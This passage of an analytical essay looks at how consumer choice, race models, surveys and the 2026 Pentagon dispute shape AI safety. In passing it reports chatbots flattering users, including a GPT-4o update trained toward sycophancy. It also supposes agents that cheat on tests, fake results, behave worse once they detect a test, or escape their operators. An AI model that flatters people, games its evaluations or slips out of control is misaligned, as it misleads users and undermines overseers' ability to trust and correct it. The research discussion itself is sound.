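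These experiments are weak evidence about people, since two models gave opposite answers to the same question. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data may have influenced the choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested newer language models in a race between two companies, where unsafe work is faster but raises a company's risk of losing everything. Its main finding is that the models choose more extreme policies than people do.

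### Pledges in a race

The three-population model has no race between developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies competing for a large prize. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round of safe development and the risk of disaster from unsafe development is 60%. Ignoring small costs and revenues during development, two safe companies get 50 each. Two unsafe companies finish sooner, which raises the prize per round to 150, but they keep it only 40% of the time, so they expect 30 each. An unsafe company racing a safe one expects 60 and leaves its rival with nothing. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were safe.

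The conflict disappears when the risk of disaster is low or high. Below one third, two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones, and above seven ninths, safe development spreads without intervention. Han and colleagues therefore see a need for governance only between these limits. A regulator who punishes all unsafe work without knowing which range the industry is in risks suppressing work that would have been beneficial.

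Their alternative is a voluntary pledge. It takes effect only if both companies agree, and a company that breaks it faces punishment from its rival or from an outside institution. A company that makes no pledge can take risks without being punished. At a 60% risk, two companies that keep their pledges get 50 each. If a rival refuses to pledge, the willing company works unsafely too, and each expects 30. The refuser therefore cannot get the 60 that comes from racing a safe company.

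At low risk, enforceable pledges do better than blanket punishment when punishment is effective and punishers lose little by it, because blanket punishment then deters too much risk-taking. At intermediate risk, pledges have the largest advantage when punishment is weak or punishers lose a lot by it, because pledges leave unsafe companies without an easily exploited rival. At risks of 75% and 90%, both approaches produce mostly safe development.

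These results are the best formal case for voluntary commitments, but they depend on enforcement. When punishment was inefficient, some companies in the model made the pledge and then broke it. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to make companies keep their pledges. AI companies' actual promises are much weaker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that there is no forum in which the laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

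### Harm to non-users

Nearly all these results count only the effects on the players. Suppose an unsafe system gives its user half the benefit *b* of a safe one (*e* = 0.5) and harms strangers by 4.5*b*. Its net value to everyone is then −4*b*, so adoption is worthwhile overall only if at least four fifths of developers are safe. But the user benefits from both kinds of system, and so adopts even if no developers are safe.

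Conditional trust stops working in this case, because someone who benefits from AI whether or not regulators do their job has no selfish reason to make adoption depend on whether regulators do it. A large enough fine still deters developers from unsafe work, whoever would suffer the harm. But without conditional trust, regulators need another reason to enforce the rules, such as a budget that does not depend on adoption.

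The case for letting companies opt out of pledges is also weaker if disasters harm outsiders. At a 20% risk of disaster, two unsafe companies expect a combined 120 per round, compared with 100 if both are safe. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, outsiders would expect to lose 30 per round, more than the 20 the companies gain. Han and colleagues would not intervene in this race, whereas a rule that protected outsiders would slow it down.

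*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) includes harm to others in its model. Users talk to one another about harm and may switch to a more careful AI agent, but the community is not always protected even if everyone switches. The agent may define harm differently from the community, or the damage may occur beyond the period anyone is considering.

The omission would matter less if users and non-users faced the same dangers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. That may be true of an agent that escapes its operator's control, but not of fraud or fake sexual images.

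### A market of few firms

The simulations of finite populations typically use 100 developers who copy one another, but the frontier AI market has a handful of companies that plan ahead and watch particular rivals. With three developers, the share of safe ones can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. At *e* = −4, a user who cannot tell them apart needs all three to be safe.

Having few firms can make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe and respond to each other. If AI capabilities advance beyond what safety research can handle, the firms risk a disaster that ends both their profits. They race when this risk is low, can hold back without government intervention when it is high enough, and may do either at intermediate levels. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a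 firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This supports disclosure rules even where firms might restrain themselves. But the firms consider only their own profits, so they may race even when the danger to everyone else would justify slowing down.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it, all of whom must invest a minimum amount in safety. It concludes that setting this minimum too low can backfire.

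*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing to build AI that surpasses human experts. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common limit on research would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If the laboratories kept racing but each had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, the probability would fall only to 53.6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast the real risk.

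If just one of Gan's laboratories adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed. Han and colleagues could let companies opt out because an unsafe company in their model risks only its own payoff. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake, so a pledge to slow down achieves little unless it binds them all.

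## Experiments and surveys on what users know and prefer

Game-theoretic models of AI governance assume that users can follow a regulator's record, act on a journalist's warning or check a chatbot's work. Experiments and surveys can show whether real users know enough to do these things, and what they would give up for a better-behaved product. So far, researchers have mostly studied privacy and flattery.

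### Putting a price on privacy

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans would review the conversations, whether the company would train its model on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

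Zou estimated the dollar values from people's choices between plans, rather than asking them to name a sum. The estimates come from a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each plan a score. Each feature and each dollar of the price adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If two plans score *V*₁ and *V*₂, the probability under the model that a respondent picks the first is exp(*V*₁)/(exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂)). Zou fitted the model by finding the amounts that best match the choices people made.

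Suppose that each extra dollar a month lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and that human review lowers it by 0.448. If two plans are otherwise identical, about 61% of people will pick the one without human review. Raising that plan's price by $11.20 a month would lower its score by 0.448, making people equally likely to pick either plan. Avoiding human review is therefore worth 0.448/0.04, or $11.20 a month.

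Zou found that respondents valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. The value they placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they did not consider sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same.

These sums warrant some caution because Zou works for a commercial firm, Profound, and nobody in the experiment had to pay for the plan they chose. The estimates exclude cases where people wanted neither plan, so they describe trade-offs among people willing to take one. Zou gives no margins of error for the dollar values.

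Another survey suggests that Zou's amounts may be too high. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment between $1 and $500. Users wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11.40 or less. If we take both surveys literally, a typical user values keeping humans out of their conversations about as much as having AI at all. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so a typical user would probably pay less than $11.40 for a month of AI. The questions in both surveys were hypothetical. I trust Zou's ranking of the three features more than the amounts.

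In an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value. Those who used the personalised AI bid more than those who did not, although theory predicted the opposite. The bids fit the economic argument that people will pay to avoid a harm to themselves once they can see the risk. However, the label removed all doubt about leaks, which few real certificates could do.

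### Concern without knowledge

More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Yet about 60% did not know whether their own assistant was trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. People who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than otherwise similar people who didn't. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more steps. Zou concludes that the problem is a lack of information rather than interest. That may be right, but the survey cannot establish it, because people who already meant to protect themselves may have been more likely to look up the policy. An experiment that told a random half of users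 about the policy would be a better test.

Trust doesn't seem to depend on detailed knowledge either. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, and the figure for Gemini was 60%. Zou suggests that they were relying on the OpenAI and Google brands. For Anthropic's Claude, the share was 41% among non-users and 76% among users. Using Claude may have raised people's trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Either way, a user can learn very little from a year of good answers about who has read their conversations.

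### Safety has no price yet

No published experiment seems to measure what users would pay for a safer AI model, or whether a safety label would change which chatbot they choose. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it studied ethical principles and did not include prices.

Researchers asked each of 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Participants then made 11 choices between two systems, each of which came with four of 11 principles. Privacy had the largest effect on their choices, followed by fairness, transparency and trust. Avoiding harm came fifth, but it mattered more in the medical setting, where a mistake could injure the participant.

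The averages hide large differences between people. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their choices. One group, with 8% of participants, cared far more about avoiding harm than about anything else. The largest, with 47%, slightly preferred responsibility (somebody answering for what the system does) but otherwise showed almost no preference among the principles. The researchers suggest these people may trust institutions to oversee AI for them. They may also have found the descriptions too vague to care about, or clicked through the online survey without much thought.

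Sustainability and solidarity, which largely benefit other people, came last. Economic theory would predict this of self-interested buyers, but the result is weak evidence about safety because the study did not separate harm to the user from harm to strangers. A direct test would offer people the $3 monitor from the earlier example, tell half that it protects their own files and half that it protects strangers' servers, and vary the price. If both groups paid about the same, the case for leaving strangers' safety to consumer choice would be much stronger.

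### Whether users reward flattery

Researchers know more about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. If users reward it, competition will push companies to make their chatbots sycophantic even when this makes the advice worse.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

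Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so many may not have known that they were choosing flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added another experiment for the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and again found that people trusted and preferred the flattering replies.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a seemingly opposite result. Their 1,510 participants made decisions such as how much money to invest or share with a stranger. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some of these decisions and to one instructed to be more sycophantic before others. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot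 again, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The participants had some reason to answer honestly, because the choice determined which chatbot a random 1% of them got later.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user, so they did not measure how people would rate a balanced one. They had checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, designed to resemble ChatGPT, with a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was already flattering: 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. In both experiments, people preferred the chatbot that was about as flattering as the products on sale.

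What users want may also depend on the task. Someone describing a quarrel may want reassurance, while someone estimating the tax on a bonus wants the right number.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used an objective chatbot, an ordinary one, or one of two deliberately sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41, compared with 3.76 for the objective one) and trust. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

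Competition therefore seems unlikely to make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in flattery since 2024. But all of them gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and a company that made its chatbot objective might lose customers. The best hope for consumer choice is a variety of chatbots, since 45% of people in the three-way comparison preferred one that didn't flatter them.

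There is also dispute about how much harm the present level of sycophancy does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together and made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected it to drive people further apart. But the experiment mostly involved impersonal decisions. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, some of the harm falls on the person who never gets an apology, who has no say in which chatbot the user picks.

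### Predicting what an AI will do

To choose between AI agents, people also need some idea of how the agents will behave. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment that tested how well 300 Americans could predict this. Participants first made nine decisions themselves, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the model's average choice.

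On average, people gave away 27 tokens and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where two players could cooperate or betray each other, 57% of people cooperated. They expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time.

He and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale from 0, where the average prediction matches what people chose, to 1, where it matches what the AI chose. For the 100 tokens, the average prediction was about 4.4 from the human average and 17.3 from the AI's, which gives a score of 4.4/(4.4 + 17.3), or 0.20. This was the best of the nine results, and the worst was 0.08.

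People also assumed that the AI would share their tastes. On average, a participant who gave away ten more tokens than another also predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions, which counts against the idea that users will learn to choose well through practice.

These mistakes can make a better product more harmful. In a model that He and colleagues use, a user who relies on an AI loses the square of the AI's error. Suppose a user notices only a fifth of the error and would lose 1 by making a quick decision alone. If the AI's error is 5.1, the apparent loss from relying on it is (5.1/5)², or about 1.04, so the user decides alone. If the developer reduces the error to 4.9, the apparent loss falls to about 0.96. A user who can't easily study the problem then hands the decision to the AI and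 loses about 24 instead of 1.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. The experiment also used economic games and did not cover dangerous behaviour. Still, if people misjudge how an AI will split 100 tokens, they may also find it hard to predict how often an agent will exceed its instructions.

### What a diligent buyer could consult

A careful buyer can read a provider's privacy policy and safety reports, or look up the grades that outside experts give AI companies.

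Test results for individual models could also help users choose. Suppose an independent laboratory gave several AI agents the same tasks and published how often each one cheated. If one cheated in 1% of runs and another in 60%, the difference would matter to someone choosing an agent to write code or keep accounts, because an agent that fakes a result can leave its user with broken software or false figures.

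Test tasks cannot cover everything people do with agents, and models that can detect a test may behave worse in real use. Buyers would also have to find the results, understand them, and check them again whenever a new model came out. Most of Zou's respondents didn't know their own assistant's training policy, so few users are likely to do this unless the results appear where they choose a product.

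Such figures would do less for strangers, since a buyer has no financial reason to avoid an agent whose cheating harms only other people.

### Buyers and citizens

People who do little to protect themselves as customers often want the government to act. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI's development. The Pew Research Center, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

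One explanation is that people apply different values in the two roles. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that we pursue what we want for ourselves as consumers but consider what is right for the community as citizens. A person might use the cheapest agent at work and still vote for a law that requires every agent to have a monitor. On this view, we can't infer from people's purchases how much protection they think strangers should have.

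A person with a single set of values could also refuse to buy the $3 monitor but vote for a law requiring it. When an agent's harm falls on other subscribers, each subscriber loses by buying the monitor alone but gains if everyone has to buy it.

People can support regulation in a poll without giving anything up. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not a higher subscription price, and support might fall if it did. This limitation applies equally to Zou's hypothetical plans. Polls also provide little evidence about which rules people want, or whether they would accept losing a feature they like.

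People need to know more to protect themselves as buyers than to support a testing requirement as citizens. Buyers must work out which of several models is safer, and do so again with each release. People can support the requirement without knowing how any model would score, provided they trust whoever runs the tests.

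## What users did in the market

Zou's dollar values came from hypothetical plans, so records of real payments are a useful check on how people choose. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 billion card transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They looked for payments to four large providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

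In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of these services, so few people had a subscription they could cancel in protest. About 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, and nearly all subscribers had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to subscribe as people earning less than $50,000, and those under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as older people.

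The records leave out free accounts and plans that employers buy. They also cannot show why anyone chose a product, as Nordqvist points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (2026). The 2.9% refers to a narrower group of 82 million consumers who used their cards at least 20 times in a month, because the researchers were more likely to see those people's main card.

### How easily subscribers leave

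The four providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, says that 77% of OpenAI's new subscribers still pay after one month and about 45% after a year. It puts one-year retention at about 33% for xAI, 30% for Anthropic and 25% for Google, compared with nearly 70% for Netflix and Spotify.

Customers who stop paying may not have switched to a rival, since some return to the free version and others come back later or pay in a way the card data don't capture. But Egan and colleagues have other reasons to think switching costs are low. Fewer subscribers now pay for several services at once, which suggests that one chatbot increasingly does what people used to need two for. People also differ much more in how much they value AI than in which provider they prefer.

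Subscribers are also very sensitive to price. IT之家 reports an estimated price elasticity of about −4.6, which means that a 1% price rise reduces the number of paying users by about 4.6%. Suppose this applies when one company changes its price and its rivals do not, and that the elasticity stays the same for larger changes. A feature that users notice and value at $1 a month would then have the same effect as a 5% cut in the price of a $20 subscription, bringing in about 27% more subscribers.

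Because users are this sensitive to price, a company loses revenue if it raises its price to pay for something they don't notice. If the maker of the AI agent in the earlier example added the $3 monitor and raised its price from $20 to $23, it would lose about 47% of its subscribers, and its monthly revenue per 100 original subscribers would fall from $2,000 to about $1,210. A law requiring every company to add such a monitor would prevent most of this loss.

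### What makes them switch

Users switch more when companies release major new models. According to IT之家, the share of users who switched to or renewed with OpenAI or Anthropic rose by about 25% in the month that company released a stronger model, and by 23% the month after. Faisal (2026) reports in *Harvard Study* that the share of consumers paying Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6.

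The payment data therefore show that users responded mainly to price and capability. Users may also have cared about safety, but the researchers couldn't tell, because they had data on prices and release dates and no comparable measure of each product's safety. If a new model was both more capable and more reliable, they could not tell which improvement attracted customers. Capability still has an advantage over safety in attracting customers, because subscribers can judge much of it for themselves in an afternoon.

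New releases can also attract people without taking them from a rival. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study summarised by the University of Maryland, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from each other. This is compatible with frequent switching among subscribers, because most people who download an app never pay for it.

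### How much revenue users control

Consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the beginning of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. At Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, the share was about 20%. If customers who provide a tenth of each company's consumer revenue left, OpenAI would lose about 6% of its total revenue and Anthropic about 2%.

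By this measure, individual users have about three times as much leverage over OpenAI as over Anthropic. But the average paying customer spent more with Anthropic ($63 in March 2026) than with OpenAI ($22), according to card data from the research firm Consumer Edge that Frommer cites in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*. OpenAI had about five times as many paying accounts as Anthropic, which matches the ratio Egan and colleagues found.

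Consumers matter more to AI companies than the revenue they bring in suggests. The companies generally do not train their models on business customers' data, so they depend on consumers for examples of how people use chatbots. When a free user leaves, the company loses a source of these examples and the chance to show that user advertisements.

### The Pentagon dispute

The clearest case of users leaving over a company's conduct began with a military contract. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. The department demanded that AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human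 involvement.

Amodei explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that permitted every lawful use would therefore permit this. Amodei also argued that current AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons without human control.

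The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026). OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

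OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed Anthropic's two prohibitions and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. However, the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and its surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* explained that the clause did not rule out the use of location, browsing and financial data that the government could buy from brokers, a practice Amodei had warned about.

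### How many people left

ChatGPT users were organising a boycott, QuitGPT, before the Pentagon deal. It started in January or early February, and some supporters objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Trump. The deal gave the campaign a much larger audience.

The best public figures come from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

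The 295% figure compares a Saturday with a Friday, and people may delete more apps at weekends. Lee also reports that average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were three times their average over the previous 30 days, which is a better guide. Neither figure shows how many people left, because Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* contrasts the surge with a normal "daily churn of 9 per cent", but this seems to misread Sensor Tower's average daily change in uninstalls. If 9% of users left every day, ChatGPT would lose about 94% of them in a month.

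The effect on use was small by comparison. Although ChatGPT's daily active users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, they were only 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3% on the Monday. App Store rankings reflect downloads rather than use. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so even a small share of its users could greatly increase Claude's downloads.

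The campaign's own counts are less reliable. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* quoted its claim that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel paid subscriptions. IBTimes UK reported its claim that, by 5 March, more than 1.5 million had pledged to delete the app. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, reported 2.5 million signatures within about a week of the deal. The higher numbers may partly reflect growth, but the accounts differ on what people had promised to do, and nobody outside the campaign appears to have checked whether they did it.

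Even if the largest claim were true, OpenAI would have lost little revenue directly. Alberto imagined 10 million people leaving, of whom 5% had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, which over a year is about 0.4% of the $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026. If instead all 2.5 million people who reportedly signed had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, it would lose $600 million a year, or 2%. A company competing for investors, staff and new customers might still take such a loss seriously, especially if it feared that more people would leave.

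### Whether the boycott changed the contract

On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new contract language that barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's models to spy on Americans within the United States. The ban covered personal information bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

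The timing is consistent with the boycott having influenced the changes, and Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to them after "widespread backlash". But users were only part of that backlash. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes an open letter supporting Anthropic that many OpenAI employees signed. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". A company that relies on a few hundred researchers may fear resignations more than cancelled subscriptions. Journalists and legal experts were also pointing out gaps in the contract.

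Altman's explanation does not show whether lost customers prompted the change. In a message to employees that he also posted publicly, he said OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In the published extracts, he mentions appearances and poor communication, but not lost customers. Both sides may also have given up little by making the change, since OpenAI already said that it prohibited mass domestic surveillance, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about surveillance.

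The details of the new clause suggest that complaints shaped it more than cancellations did. OpenAI could infer from a jump in uninstalls that people were angry, but not that the contract should mention commercially acquired data. That point came from people who had read the wording, much as one would expect from Hirschman's account of exit and voice. The boycott probably made their criticism more urgent, but it is unclear from the app data whether OpenAI would have made the same change without it. Internal forecasts of cancellations, or a record of Altman's talks with the Pentagon, would be better evidence.

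The changes also fell short of what critics wanted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but said it did not address autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) remained critical, arguing that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised further questions. The parties had not formally signed the new text when Axios published its report.

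The clause is also hard to enforce. It bars intentional surveillance, so a breach might depend on what officials meant to do, and the work happens on classified systems that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI says that its own safety software and staff with security clearance will let it verify compliance, and that it could terminate the contract after a violation, though it would lose a customer by doing so.

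Even with these weaknesses, the episode is the best evidence so far that consumer choice can help people who are not customers. Someone whose location data the Pentagon buys may never have used ChatGPT. In the earlier economic model, purely self-interested users would ignore that person's loss, yet many people left or threatened to leave over it. Some may have feared being surveilled themselves, but that risk is small compared with the effort of switching chatbots. However, the new clause protected only "U.S. persons and nationals", even though Claude also topped the iPhone charts in Germany, Canada and several other countries.

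The case was unusually favourable to users. The dispute was simple, the two companies were clearly opposed, and switching was easy. Anthropic made switching easier by releasing a tool that imported a user's stored memory from another chatbot, as Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported. Users also seem to have judged Anthropic mainly on the Pentagon dispute, since Claude rose to first place in the same week that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It would be much harder to build a campaign around a hidden fault in a model's safety testing.

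### Whether the new users stayed

If people return to ChatGPT after a few weeks, a company can ignore the next boycott. Surveys suggest that Claude kept at least some of its new users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April.

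Only about 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude, so these estimates are imprecise. The upward trend was statistically significant when Epoch tested Claude alone, but not after a correction for testing ten services. All three surveys took place after the Pentagon deal, so they cannot show what share of people used Claude before the boycott. The respondents were also different each time, so the results cannot show whether the same people kept using it.

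Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the American chatbot app market rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. TechRadar reported that Claude's spike had begun to subside by April, but it relied on Statcounter's web referral data, which measure how often people click from a chatbot to another website.

ChatGPT was already losing market share before the boycott. According to Alberto, its share of the American app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, or about 2 points a month. From January to April 2026 it fell only slightly faster, by an average of 2.4 points a month. Claude gained 11.6 points while ChatGPT lost 7.2, so some of Claude's growth must have come from other apps or from people new to chatbots.

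Claude's growth also had other causes. Consumer spending on it began to accelerate around the end of 2025, according to Frommer, and the release of Claude 4.6 overlapped with the boycott. In February Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 124th in the App Store in late January and had climbed a long way before the Pentagon dispute became front-page news. Separating these influences would require data on when each user left ChatGPT and why.

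The closest data on individual customers come from YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which uses emailed receipts. It followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services at the end of December 2025. By the end of June 2026, about two thirds still paid for both, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% paid only for ChatGPT, so those who dropped just one service were about five times as likely to drop ChatGPT as Claude.

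These customers had chosen Claude before the boycott, so they may have been leaving ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Among people who paid only for ChatGPT in December, 80.4% were still subscribers in June. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one-year retention of 45% in the card data, because YipitData started with existing subscribers, many of whom had already stayed for months, whereas the card figure is measured from each customer's first payment. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations. No published study seems to have followed the people who left ChatGPT that weekend.

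### When users wanted the riskier model

User pressure can also work against changes that companies make partly for safety. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and some people became attached to its conversational style. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and said that reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" was one of the improvements. Users protested, and OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o.

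*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Many GPT-4o users objected. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, and this time protests did not stop it.

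Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by topic, reason and demand. People wrote about relationships and working habits they had built up over time, and doubted that newer models were adequate replacements. They also questioned how OpenAI made and announced its decisions. The hashtag attracted people who already wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the posts cannot show how many users agreed with them.

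Some of these demands, such as longer notice or being told which model is answering, were reasonable consumer complaints rather than opposition to safety. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for retiring an old model. But the campaign shows that the users with the strongest feelings about a product may be the people a safety measure is meant to protect. It also qualifies the evidence that switching is easy. A rival chatbot may be a good substitute for most subscribers but not for those who value one model's personality, which helps explain why these users put so much effort into complaining.

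Users also influence models without complaining or leaving. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped push the model towards flattery. Users did not have to ask for a flattering chatbot, because training turned their approval of individual answers into a general tendency.

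This is the fastest form of consumer choice, and it rewards whatever pleases users in the moment. As in the sycophancy experiments, users may not recognise the flattery they approve of, so a company that relies on their ratings can misjudge quality. Companies can use ratings more carefully, but then someone has to decide when to disregard users' approval.

### A government as a customer

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department was the most powerful customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions. It rejected Anthropic as a supplier for refusing to allow certain uses, while consumers rewarded the company for the same refusal. Companies respond to all their customers, and large customers can negotiate terms that individual subscribers never see.

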